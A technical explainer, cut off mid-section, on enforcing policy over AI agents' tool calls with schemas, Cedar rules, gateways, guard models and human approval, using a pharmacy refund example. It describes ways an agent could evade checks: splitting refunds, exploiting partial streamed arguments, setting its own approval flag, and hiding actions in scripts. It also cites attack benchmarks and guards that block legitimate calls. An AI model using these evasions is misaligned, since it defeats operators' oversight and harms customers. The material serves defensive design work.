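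In OpenAI's own test on complicated schemas, an older GPT-4 model matched the schema less than 40% of the time. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on such schemas, matched it 93% of the time, and 100% of the time with the constraint added.

Newer models do not necessarily follow schemas better without the constraint. Ronacher found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, such as `requireUnique`, to calls for a file-editing tool, while older Claude models did not. When he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 did this about 20% of the time. The invented fields never appeared in his runs with strict mode on, or when he sent a fresh one-message request. One session can't establish a general rate, but it shows that a short test may miss the problem.

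According to Ronacher, Claude Code silently drops unknown fields and accepts alternative names for known ones. That is convenient for editing files but risky for enforcing a policy. Suppose the pharmacy's payment service accepts `total` as another name for `amount`, while the check reads only `amount`. If a call sets `amount` to 40 and `total` to 140, the check could approve $40 and the service could pay out $140. The harness should reject unknown fields even in strict mode, parse the arguments once, and pass the same parsed values to both the check and the payment service.

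A deployer also has to make sure that strict mode is on. OpenAI's Responses API tries to convert each schema to a form that strict mode accepts. If it can't, it falls back to best effort and marks the tool `strict: false` in the response, where the harness can detect it. OpenAI's Chat Completions API leaves strict mode off by default. Strict mode doesn't apply when a fine-tuned OpenAI model makes several calls in one response. Anthropic allows 20 strict tools per request, so a deployer with more should prioritize tools that move money or disclose records.

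Even strict mode has exceptions. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists refusals and responses that hit their length limit before the output is complete. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the same two and adds that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. If the refund tool's `reason` argument had the option "Wrong item", the call could contain "Wrong Item", and a rule that looked for an exact match would miss it.

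### Valid form and permission

With strict mode, software does not need to validate a tool call's fields and types. Anthropic advertises the mode with the phrase "No need to validate and retry tool calls". The pharmacy still has to decide whether to carry out the call, and most of the information it needs for that decision is not in the record.

| Question about the $140 refund | Where the answer comes from |
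|---|---|
| Are both arguments there, and is the amount a number? | The schema, in strict mode |
| Does order 58213 exist? | The order database |
| Did this customer place it? | The order database and the login session |
| Did the customer pay at least $140 for it? | The payment records |
| Has a member of staff approved the refund? | The staff system |

The model may even have made up the order number. Anthropic notes that when a user leaves out a required argument, Claude Opus usually asks for it, but Claude Sonnet may fill in a plausible value. In its example, the user asks about the weather without naming a place, and the model looks up New York. Strict mode doesn't prevent this, because once the model starts a call, the grammar makes it fill in every required argument. With OpenAI, developers can make an argument optional by allowing null as its value. The pharmacy could allow null for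 the order number and have the harness ask the customer for the number when it receives null.

The $100 limit is better enforced by a check after generation than by the schema, because the check can hold a correct request over the limit for approval. Anthropic's strict mode rejects schemas that contain minimum or maximum values, though a deployer could get around this by listing every permitted amount. If a customer were owed $140, the grammar would then exclude the correct number, and if the model went on with the call it would have to request a smaller sum. That call would pass every check, and no one on the staff would learn that the customer was owed more.

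Listing the permitted values makes more sense for the order number. The harness has the customer's login, so it could build a schema for each request that allows only that customer's orders. The model could then not enter anyone else's order number, though it might still choose the wrong one of the customer's own. The provider has to compile each new schema, and in 2024 this took OpenAI up to 10 seconds for a typical schema. Anthropic also keeps compiled schemas for up to 24 hours without the protection it gives health information in messages, so the list must not contain the names of medicines. The order server should still check who owns the order, since requests for a record may not all come through this tool.

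### Choosing which calls the model can make

The simplest way to control a tool is to leave it off the list of tools offered to the model. The pharmacy can omit `issue_refund` until the customer has logged in. This works better than forbidding the tool in the prompt, because models don't always obey prompts. In strict mode, Anthropic guarantees that the name in a call belongs to an available tool. The harness should still reject calls to any tool it has not offered, as OpenAI's sample code does with an unknown name. With OpenAI's tool search, the model can load more tools during a conversation, so the pharmacy also has to keep a withheld tool out of the searchable tools.

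Changing the list of tools can be expensive. Providers cache the beginning of a prompt to avoid processing it again, and a change to the tool definitions makes the cached copy useless. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting avoids this by limiting the model to some of the tools while the full list stays in the request. Both providers also have a `none` option that prevents all tool calls.

OpenAI's `required` and Anthropic's `any` settings force the model to call at least one tool, and both providers also let the deployer name a specific tool the model must call. A deployer could require the model to send every reply through a `send_message` tool, so that each message arrives as an argument the harness can hold while a guard model checks it.

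Forcing a model to call one tool doesn't prevent it from calling others in the same response. The notebook *Tool choice* (Albert, 2024, since updated) forces Claude Haiku 5.5 to call a tool that rates the mood of a tweet. The tweet also contained a simple arithmetic problem, and the model called a calculator as well. Similarly, if the pharmacy forced a call to `get_order`, the response could also include a call to `issue_refund`.

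Several of Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, return an error if a request forces a tool call. A rule that depends on forcing would fail if the pharmacy upgraded to one of them. If a step must always happen, such as looking up the customer's identity, it is safer for the harness to do it in code before sending the request.

### One call at a time

Both providers let the model make several calls in one response by default. Suppose the model requests two refunds of $70 for the same order. If the harness checks both before it pays either, each looks like the first refund on that order and is below $100, so the customer receives $140 without approval.

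Turning off parallel tool calls limits the model to at most one call per response. OpenAI's setting guarantees this, as does Anthropic's when the model is free to choose whether to call a tool. When the deployer forces a call, Anthropic's setting yields exactly one. The harness has to include the setting in every request of the loop, because each request's setting applies only to its own response.

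The harness can also avoid the problem without turning parallel calls off. Anthropic lets the deployer run the calls in any order, so the harness can check and pay the first refund, record it, and only then check the second. Turning parallel calls off also lets the model receive the first result before it proposes anything else, so it may explain the delay to the customer instead of requesting another refund. However, it adds a request for each call, which matters little for refunds but slows down an agent that has to look up ten orders. Neither method stops the model from requesting the second $70 in its next response, so the check needs a running total for each order.

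OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, a newer feature, makes the order of tool calls harder to control. The model writes a JavaScript program that can call tools in loops or in parallel without returning the intermediate results to the model, so the program may make its next call before the model has seen the last result. The application still runs its own tools, so the pharmacy can check every call. The application also controls which tools a program may use, so the pharmacy could allow `get_order` in programs but require the model to call `issue_refund` directly.

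### Streamed arguments

Many applications stream the response, meaning the provider sends it in pieces as the model writes. For a tool call, OpenAI first sends an event with the tool's name, then pieces of the arguments, and finally an event named `response.function_call_arguments.done` with the whole call.

The harness has to wait for that last event before it checks the amount. The refund might arrive in two pieces, `{"order_id":"58213","amount":14` and `0}`. A program that added the closing brace after the first piece would read the amount as $14 instead of $140 and approve the refund. The first digit of any number above 100 is itself a number below 100, so a check on unfinished arguments can approve a refund of almost any size.

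A response that reaches its length limit can break off at the same place, so the second piece never arrives. Anthropic's API then reports the stop reason `max_tokens`, and Anthropic advises resending the request with a higher limit. In a stream, the stop reason is empty at first and arrives later, in a `message_delta` event. The harness should wait for it before running anything, to rule out a truncated call and to check whether the response contains a second refund.

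The tool's name is complete much earlier, so a gateway can end the stream at the first event if the pharmacy has banned that tool altogether. To enforce a rule about arguments, the gateway has to hold back the pieces until it has checked the whole call, because the harness behind it may run the call as soon as the last piece arrives.

AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* describes a field, `eager_input_streaming`, that sets whether Claude models on Amazon's cloud use fine-grained or buffered streaming for each tool's arguments. An older header turns on fine-grained streaming for every tool where the field is unset. If the pharmacy sets the field to false for `issue_refund`, the refund arguments stay buffered even when another team's library adds the header.

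## Checking tool calls against written rules before they run

Once the harness has a complete, parsed tool call, a software checker can compare it with prewritten rules and decide whether to run it. Most of the facts needed for that decision are not in the call, so the checker has to get them from systems that the model can't influence.

### The steps of a check

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) gives pseudocode for the procedure that applies to any program that calls tools, whether or not it uses a language model. The checker returns one of four decisions: allow, deny, require approval, or transform (change the arguments). A refund at the pharmacy would go through the following steps.

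1. The harness intercepts the call and passes the parsed arguments to the checker.
2. The checker adds facts. It takes the customer's identity from the login session, the order's owner and past refunds from the pharmacy's databases, and any approval from the staff system.
3. The checker evaluates the rules and logs its decision with the reason.
4. The harness runs the call, returns an error to the model, queues the call for staff, or runs it with changed arguments.
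5. If the call ran, the harness removes anything from the result that the model should not read, such as a card number.
6. The checker updates the running total for the order and logs the outcome.

The running total has to include refunds that the checker has allowed but the payment service has not yet completed. Otherwise, two $70 refunds proposed together would both pass. If a payment fails, the checker subtracts that refund from the total.

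Sigdel and Baral also log a hint on how to fix a denied call. If the harness passes the hint to the model, the model may propose a call that complies. The pharmacy should word these messages carefully, because someone guessing order numbers could learn from "this order belongs to another customer" that the order exists.

Changing the arguments is the riskiest of the four decisions. Cutting a $140 refund to $100 could underpay the customer without anyone noticing, just as a limit in the schema could. Changes are safer when the software already has the right value, for instance when it replaces a customer number from the model with the one from the login session.

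### The refund and record rules in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for authorization rules. A rule permits or forbids a principal (whoever is making the request) to perform an action on a resource, and it can include conditions. As HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains, Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule, and rule order doesn't matter. The language has no loops and can't open files or use the network, so evaluating a rule is fast and has no side effects.

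AWS applies Cedar to agents' tool calls in AgentCore Policy, a service that has been generally available since 3 March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The service treats each tool as an action, identifies the principal from the user's login token, and attaches the token's contents as tags. A condition can use only the principal and the tool's declared inputs.

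The order's owner therefore has to arrive as an input. A request interceptor, a small program that runs before the Cedar rules, can put it there, as described in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). Suppose the pharmacy's interceptor sets three extra inputs: the customer who placed the order, the order's refund total in cents including the proposed refund, and whether staff have approved that refund. The rules could then look like this:

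```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"OrderTool___get_order",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<pharmacy gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("customer_id") &&
  principal.getTag("customer_id") == context.input.order_owner
};

permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<pharmacy gateway>"
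)
when {
  principal.hasTag("customer_id") &&
  principal.getTag("customer_id") == context.input.order_owner &&
  (context.input.refund_total_cents <= 10000 ||
   context.input.staff_approved)
};
```

The first rule lets customers read only their own orders. The second lets them receive refunds on those orders up to a total of $100, or more with approval. If the model splits a $140 refund into two calls of $70, the second call needs approval because it takes the total over $100.

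| | First $70 | Second $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer in the login token | C-204 | C-204 |
| `order_owner` | C-204 | C-204 |
| `refund_total_cents` | 7000 | 14000 |
| `staff_approved` | false | false |
| Decision | Permit | Deny, because no rule permits it |

Cedar returns only "permit" or "deny", so a refund that needs approval gets the same "deny" as a refund on someone else's order. The interceptor has the data to tell them apart and can send a refund that lacks only approval to the staff queue. Once a pharmacist approves it, the harness resubmits the call, the interceptor finds the approval, and the second rule permits the refund.

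This arrangement depends on the interceptor overwriting the three inputs every time. The tool's definition at the gateway must declare them, so a model that reads the definition could fill in `staff_approved` as true. The harness can show the model a shorter definition with only the order number and amount, but the interceptor should still discard any values for the three inputs that arrive with the call.

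Small errors in a rule matter too. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the text of an example limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code tests for `amount < 500`, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail the check despite meeting the stated requirement. The pharmacy requires approval only above $100, so its rule needs `<=`, and its tests should include refunds of $100.00 and $100.01.

### Intercepting in the harness

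Of the three places where software can intercept calls, the harness has access to the most information. It has the login session, the whole conversation and the result of every call. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three functions to connect its checker to a harness. One sets up the rules when the user's request arrives, another tests a proposed call without recording it, and the third records the call and its result once it has finished. Because testing and recording are separate, a denied or failed refund doesn't count toward a total.

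A check in the harness protects only the applications that include it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) makes the check easier to add by patching libraries that agents already use, across 14 agent frameworks. The system intercepts a call as soon as the model's response arrives and suspends the agent until a separate server decides whether to allow the call. It does not stop a program that contacts the tool directly, so the pharmacy's payment service should accept requests only from the checker.

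### Intercepting at a model gateway

A gateway between the application and the provider can apply one set of rules to many applications, but it has less information than the application does. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, can send the contents of those requests to an outside checker before the model runs, after it runs, or both. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* documents what the checker receives.

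| Field | Contents | Before the model runs | After the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `texts`, `images` | Content extracted from the message | Yes | Yes |
| `structured_messages` | The conversation with its roles | Yes | No |
| `tools` | Definitions of the tools on offer | Yes | No |
| `tool_calls` | Tool names and arguments | Earlier calls | New calls |
| `request_data` | Identifiers for the API key, user, team and end user | Yes | Yes |
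| `litellm_trace_id` | A link between calls in one conversation | Yes | Yes |

When the model proposes a $140 refund, the checker receives the amount inside a JSON string, along with the identifiers. It does not receive the conversation again, so it would have to store the earlier messages and match them by the trace identifier. It would also have to get the order's owner and past refunds from the order database and the payment service.

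The checker can have LiteLLM block the message, leave it unchanged or use a modified version. Its reply has fields for modified text, images and messages, but none for modified tool calls, although the documentation lists changing tool call arguments as one of the uses. Blocking produces an error for the whole request, whereas the harness can refuse one call, run the others and explain the refusal to the model.

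LiteLLM also lets the deployer choose what happens when the checker itself fails. By default, any error blocks the request. Setting `fail_on_error` to false lets the request through unchecked, and LiteLLM warns against this setting for a hard security boundary. Retries add delay, so with a five-second timeout and one retry, a customer could wait ten seconds for a check that never succeeds.

### Intercepting at a tool gateway

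The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses one message to ask a server for its list of tools and another to call a tool. A gateway between the agent and its tool servers can check both. It can hide tools from the list if the user is never allowed to call them. When the agent calls a tool, the message includes the arguments, so the gateway can also check whether that particular call is acceptable.

AgentCore Policy checks tool calls at the gateway before they run. It also limits the list of tools a user sees to those the rules could permit that user to call. No order number or amount exists yet when the agent requests the list, so `issue_refund` can appear there even though the gateway will later deny some refunds. According to the same AWS documentation, the rules apply only to MCP tools, and the gateway always allows MCP's separate messages for reading resources. If the pharmacy published order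 records as resources, an agent could read them without any check, so the pharmacy should offer them only through `get_order`.

The pharmacy's record rule works only if the principal identifies the customer. One of AWS's examples permits refunds for the username "refund-agent", an account that belongs to the agent. With such an account, every customer's request has the same principal, and the rule has no customer to compare with the order's owner. The agent therefore has to pass on the customer's own login token.

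AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes enforcement as deterministic, no matter how developers build the agent, and says that the service logs every decision. Both claims apply only to traffic through the gateway. Since June 2026, rules can also use the results of classifiers that look for harmful content and exposed personal data, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). Rules that use these results are soft enforcement, even though Cedar itself is deterministic.

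Microsoft introduced the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit because MCP has no built-in way to check a call before it runs. The toolkit was in public preview as of April 2026. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions, checks each call against rules written in YAML or the policy languages Cedar and Rego, and inspects the results before they reach the agent. Microsoft says evaluating typical rules adds less than a millisecond.

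The company also ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against agents protected only by safety instructions in the prompt, and reported a violation rate of 26.67%. This internal test supports adding an outside check, but it does not show how many attacks the toolkit stops. Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit judges each call separately and does not yet detect harmful sequences of permitted calls. The pharmacy would have to supply its running total as a fact, as it does with Cedar.

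### Asking a person

The refund rule needs a way to wait for a human decision. In the system by Yuan and colleagues, the agent stops completely while its software checks every two seconds, for up to five minutes, whether a reviewer has decided. This suits an engineer watching the agent, but the pharmacy's staff may take an hour to decide. The pharmacy's harness should therefore queue the refund and let the agent tell the customer that a decision will follow.

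The reviewer in that system sees the tool's name, its full arguments and the reasons for the alert. A pharmacist would also need the order, payment and earlier refunds from the databases. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute because the customer's messages may have influenced it.

An approval should cover one order, one amount and a limited period. If the staff system recorded only that order 58213 was "approved", the model could later propose a larger refund on that order, and the interceptor would again set `staff_approved` to true. The interceptor should compare the proposed amount with the approved amount and cancel the approval after the payment.

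Some systems use a score to decide which calls go to a person. Sigdel and Baral define it as

R(call) = w₁ · r(tool) + w₂ · r(arguments) + w₃ · r(context)

where each r is a risk rating and each w is the weight it receives. A call needs approval when R reaches a threshold. This could help to select unusual refunds below $100 for review. It is a poor way to enforce the limit itself, because a low rating for the context could offset a high rating for the amount and leave a $140 refund below the threshold. A fixed limit should remain a separate rule.

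Requests for approval take up staff time, so Tiffany and colleagues send the agent a denial with an explanation instead of asking the user. On one set of long tasks, the agent resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On shorter tasks, where the blocked action was usually the one the user wanted, only 31% of denied calls led to an allowed one. Yuan and colleagues measured how fast their system intercepted calls but not how good reviewers' decisions were, which matters just as much for a refund waiting for review.

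### Writing rules by hand and compiling them

The pharmacy can write its two strict rules by hand. This is harder for an airline with pages of conditions on cancellations and baggage, and several systems use a language model to help write the rules.

The simplest way is to translate one sentence at a time. AgentCore Policy accepts a rule in English, drafts the Cedar version and checks it against the tool's schema. According to AWS, it also uses automated reasoning to find rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. These checks can't establish what the pharmacy meant by a rule such as "Large refunds need approval", which has no single correct translation until someone specifies the amount.

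*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compile whole policy documents into code before deployment. A language model reads the document, links each clause to the tools it governs, and writes examples of requests that comply with the clause and requests that violate it. A second step turns the examples into tests, and a model writes a checking function for each tool and revises it until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. The finished function can use the call's arguments, the chat history and other read-only tools.

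The researchers tested each stage on the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. GPT-4o found 77% of the relevant passages for each tool, and 88% of the passages it selected were relevant. Adding unrelated policies to the document lowered its combined score from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73. Code written by GPT-4.1 from the automatic mapping of passages to tools passed 75% of the researchers' handwritten tests, compared with 82% when people did the mapping.

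The next test used 22 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The original agent had the policy in its prompt and succeeded in 45% of attempts, and the compiled checks raised this to 68.5%. The chance of succeeding in all ten attempts at a task rose from 22.7% to 50%. Showing the model the full policy again before every action raised that chance only to 27.3%. The models are now old and the sample is small, but the results suggest that repeating the policy to the model helps much less than checking its tool calls against the policy.

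If the mapper misses a clause, the compiled code will not enforce it. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore include an optional stage that shows an expert which parts of the document no rule covers.

A solver can search for other gaps. In the method of Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, a language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past attacks. The designers also state properties that must always hold. The solver then looks for a case r and a decision v such that

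r is a possible case, the rules give decision v for r, and v breaks a required property.

If the pharmacy's property is "no refund total above $100 without approval", and someone adds a rule that permits all refunds on damaged goods, the solver would give a damaged item worth $140 as a counterexample. The model revises the rules until the solver finds no counterexample, and an administrator confirms them. The guarantee covers only the stated properties, and it holds only if the facts used at run time are correct. A language model supplies some of those facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted message.

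### Generating rules for each task

A general-purpose assistant is harder to govern with fixed rules, because the same action can be right for one task and wrong for another. For example, the assistant should send money when the user asks for a payment, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. Researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst therefore have a language model write a new policy for each task. The model reads only the user's request and the tool documentation, so instructions hidden in an email can't affect how the policy is written.

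The policy is a pattern of permitted calls. For "refund my order 58213", it might be:

```
get_order(order_id="58213")@order .
issue_refund(order_id="58213", amount=PREDICATE(at_most_paid))

def at_most_paid(v):
    return v <= order.result["total_paid"]
```

The dot means the refund can run only after the lookup. `@order` stores the result of the lookup, and the function compares the proposed refund with the amount in that record. If the task depends on something the agent hasn't read yet, such as a to-do list, the policy can leave a gap that the generator fills later. A policy can also use a language model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email summarizes a given document.

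On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks, four current models each completed one to five fewer tasks under these policies than without restrictions. To measure security, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, while a simple list of allowed tools ruled out 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the policies ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the list ruled out 32.4%. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attack goals themselves and aimed them at tools the task needed, where a list of allowed tools is weakest.

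The pharmacy couldn't use such a policy in place of its own rules, because the method treats the user's request as the standard for what is allowed, while the pharmacy's rules exist partly to restrict its users. If a customer asked for someone else's order record, a policy that accurately reflected the request would permit the lookup. Generating a policy also took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, which is far too long for a customer in a chat. The delay would matter less for an employee's assistant that works for several minutes on its own.

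### Effects on task success and attacks

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found a case where blocking tool calls made an agent more useful. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed call, including a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database was wrong although no tool had returned an error.

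Four short programs, called gates, read the proposed call and the database before any change is made. One checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. Its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with the gates, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a larger repeat with new random seeds. The share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded rose from 8% to 26%.

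The gain came mostly from tasks where a gate blocked something. On those 26 tasks, success rose by 19.2 points. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. Weighting the two groups by size gives the overall gain:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 ≈ 12.4 points.

A company whose agent rarely proposes forbidden calls should therefore expect a smaller improvement, and gates may not help at all if the tools already reject those calls. The tools in the benchmark's retail section do reject them, and success on eight tasks there fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. That drop is within the range of chance, and most of it came from a programming error that blocked corrected calls.

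In an audit of the blocked calls, the cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42. The other 40 calls it blocked are part of the benchmark's correct solution. The pharmacy could find such errors by running a new rule on past calls and reading the ones it would have blocked.

A gate also can't make an agent recover from a rejection. On one task, GPT-4o-mini kept triggering the same rejection and failed all five attempts. Gates did help on another task, where the customer gave false information to try to get a forbidden cancellation. All 16 runs with the gates succeeded, while runs without them succeeded at most once, because the gate checked the database, not the customer's claims.

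GPT-5.2, a newer model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. They also wrote the gates for the same tasks they tested them on, and did not try a more forceful prompt instead. Part of the improvement may come from the rejection messages, which describe what the model did wrong.

Sigdel and Baral found that strict rules sharply reduced task completion. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls in 225 simulated runs, with one in five eligible calls altered to be unsafe. Checking only argument types, or adding lists of allowed tools, prevented none of the violations. Limits on arguments and budgets prevented 59.7%, and adding approvals raised this to 68.1%. The share of tasks completed fell from 35.6% to 13.3% with the limits, and to 6.7% with approvals added. No language model took part, so nothing could choose a different action after a denial. The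 test therefore probably overstates the loss for an agent that can adapt.

Yuan and colleagues tested a checker designed to catch attacks rather than enforce business rules. It searches each call's arguments for 22 patterns, such as database commands hidden in text, and then applies any rules that the deployer has written. It blocked all 48 attacks in the team's own test suite. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, and all six were database queries containing "or". The median delay over 1,000 calls on a local machine was 8.3 milliseconds, and 1% of calls were delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. The delay measurements are useful, but the perfect score is weak evidence that the checker would stop new attacks, because the suite drew on well-known techniques that such patterns exist to catch.

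### Guard models for the same kinds of rule

A guard model can apply a written rule without anyone turning it into code. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared several guards with an agent that had the policy in its prompt. The team, from AWS AI Labs, built its own test set, PolicyGym, in simulated business software. The ten kinds of rule include limits on amounts, access only to one's own records and approval by two people. Every violation uses a permitted tool, so a guard has to check the call's arguments or the data to detect it.

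The main test has 1,070 episodes, half of them violations. The guards checked a fixed set of tool calls that the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, had proposed without access to the policy.

| Set-up | Violating episodes that got through | Compliant episodes refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a specialized guard | 32.5% | 2.8% |
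| GPT-6-luna as guard | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The team built the test from violating calls made by an agent without the policy, so the 98.5% is not a normal rate of violations. The agent with the policy could revise its plan, while the guards could only judge existing calls, so those results compare two ways of running a system, not two judges of identical calls. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and a customer who kept trying might succeed more often against any of these set-ups.

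The team trained the Qwen guard over ten rounds. In each round, an attacker model wrote requests, and the team ran the resulting calls in the simulator and used the labeled outcomes as training examples. The gain carried over to simulated businesses the guard had not seen in training, where it missed 7.9% of violations. On VIOLA, an outside collection of recordings from systems with several agents, the trained guard missed 18.75% of violations and blocked something in 12 of the 18 compliant recordings.

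Shang and colleagues did not compare the guards with a complete set of executable rules, which they recommend using where one exists. Their labeling program had to give a definite verdict on every test case, though it could also use records of what the call did. A few lines of Cedar can check a limit on amounts or who owns a record from the facts, so the pharmacy has no reason to rely on a guard that lets through 8% of violations for such rules.

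A guard could still be useful for choosing which calls a person should review. The trained model can mark a call for verification without blocking it. It marked or blocked 96.8% of violating calls and 5.3% of compliant ones. The pharmacy could use it to send suspicious refunds under $100 to staff, for example when the customer's account of a damaged parcel doesn't match the courier's record.

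## What a check on tool calls does not catch

A checker evaluates a tool call using the tool's name, the call's arguments and a few facts it looks up. It can't stop an action that never passes through it, or evaluate a call whose effects can't be determined from its arguments. A rule that applies to each call separately misses a total that builds up over several calls. A call can also satisfy every rule and still do something nobody wanted.

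### Actions that never reach the checker

An agent's harness is an ordinary program, so it can write a file, start another program or open a network connection without calling a tool. None of these actions pass through a gateway in front of the tool servers. Toyoda, Leung and U's *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect. It also describes eight set-ups, which range from no check, through gateways and checks inside the harness, to a check in the operating system's kernel, the core that programs go through to open files and connections.

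The researchers then ran 15 test actions under each set-up. A script replayed them, so no language model took part and every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with the checker's log. They counted an action as checked if the checker made any decision about it, right or wrong.

All eight set-ups used an agent harness called Pi. One gateway set-up was repeated with a second harness, OpenClaw, and gave the same counts. Most of the gateway runs used a module from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the kernel run used the policy engine presented in *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

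| Where the check is | Calls to remote tool servers | Calls to tool servers on the same machine | Two direct network connections | File writes, new programs, access to credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Gateway, with other outgoing traffic blocked | Checked | Unchecked | Blocked | Unchecked |
| The same, with local tool servers behind the gateway | Checked | Checked | Blocked | Unchecked |
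| Harness, with or without a gateway | Checked | Checked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Kernel (ActPlane) | Unchecked | Unchecked | One checked, one missed | Checked |

A gateway and a harness check together covered all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. Adding the gateway gave the checkers more information about some calls but did not cover any more actions. ActPlane covered seven of the other eight actions and no tool calls. Combining it with a harness check might therefore have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but that combination was not tested. A kernel check can read a file path or a network address, but it cannot identify which tool call or customer the action belongs to.

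Toyoda and colleagues conclude that five of the 15 routes escape every check outside the kernel. Their tests used only one of those five, so the conclusion rests mostly on analysis. The list may also be incomplete, since the researchers drew it up in discussion with two AI models.

The pharmacy can close the other routes more easily than it can check them. It can let the harness connect only to the model provider and the gateway, and keep the payment credentials on the payment server. Both direct connections failed in the two runs with blocked outgoing traffic, which supports this approach. The pharmacy can't block provider-run tools this way, because they act from the provider's servers.

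### Calls whose arguments hide their effect

A call to `issue_refund` includes the amount, but a call to a terminal tool includes only a command, which may start a script that does something not shown in the call. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that must run the tests before it commits code. If the agent has put the commit inside a script, the later call contains only the script's name, and a check on tool calls doesn't detect the commit.

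Agents that operate a screen are even harder to check, because their tools are clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that an agent may check out on Amazon only if the total is under $50. The call that places the order may contain only two screen coordinates. Clicking the same coordinates does something else on another page or at another screen resolution, so no rule about coordinates can express the limit.

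When an agent calls a named tool, trusted software connects the name to the operation. *Secure-CUA* (2026) points out that a screen action needs an extra step, which matches a description such as "the cancel button" to an element on the page. If that step goes wrong, the agent can press the wrong button even though the check approved the right description.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty as a semantic gap, in which people write the policy at one level of abstraction and software has to enforce it at another. A deployer can narrow the gap by offering tools with more specific meanings or by checking a call's effects at a lower level of the system.

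**Narrower tools** are the simplest remedy. When Tiffany and colleagues tested their policy engine on long tasks, they removed a general Python tool from every agent and required each policy to list the terminal commands it allowed. This affected a handful of tasks that would otherwise have used the Python tool. The pharmacy's agent doesn't need a terminal because it uses only `get_order` and `issue_refund`, but a coding agent would be much less useful without one.

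Sandboxes and operating-system permissions limit what a command can reach, however the agent writes it, so they can keep every script away from the customer database. But they only control access, so if a script is allowed to contact the payment service, they can't allow a $60 refund and block a $600 one. A bare "permission denied" error also doesn't show the agent which rule it broke or how to comply.

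ActPlane adds rules about actions and their order to the kernel, and returns an explanation when it blocks something. On its developers' own benchmark, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, which included pattern checks on tool calls. It slowed agents' work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%. It does not inspect file contents, and a rule that names one program does not cover another that does the same job.

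Zheng and colleagues also examined the instruction files that developers had written for agents in 64 software projects. Of the 1,361 rules they found, 17% concerned reasoning, communication or style, and 38% concerned what a file contains. A kernel check could enforce only the remaining 45%, and for many of those, someone must first work out details such as which command "run the tests" refers to.

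For browser agents, Meng and colleagues propose **checking the web request** as a remedy. When a click places an order, the browser sends the website a request with an address and named fields, which a browser extension can compare with a policy. The extension needs a map of the site that lists what each request does. In the team's tests, it blocked the attacks in the WASP benchmark and increased response times by 7.25% to 15%.

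Websites rarely publish such maps, according to *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026). Without a map, the system in that paper can only allow or block whole sites, so it stopped five attacks that led to other sites but could not distinguish between operations on the same site. If the pharmacy's agent used the pharmacy's own back office through a browser, the pharmacy could write the map itself. But once it knows which request issues a refund, it could offer that request as a tool instead. The method is more useful for sites that the deployer doesn't control, such as a courier's.

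### Limits that apply to several calls together

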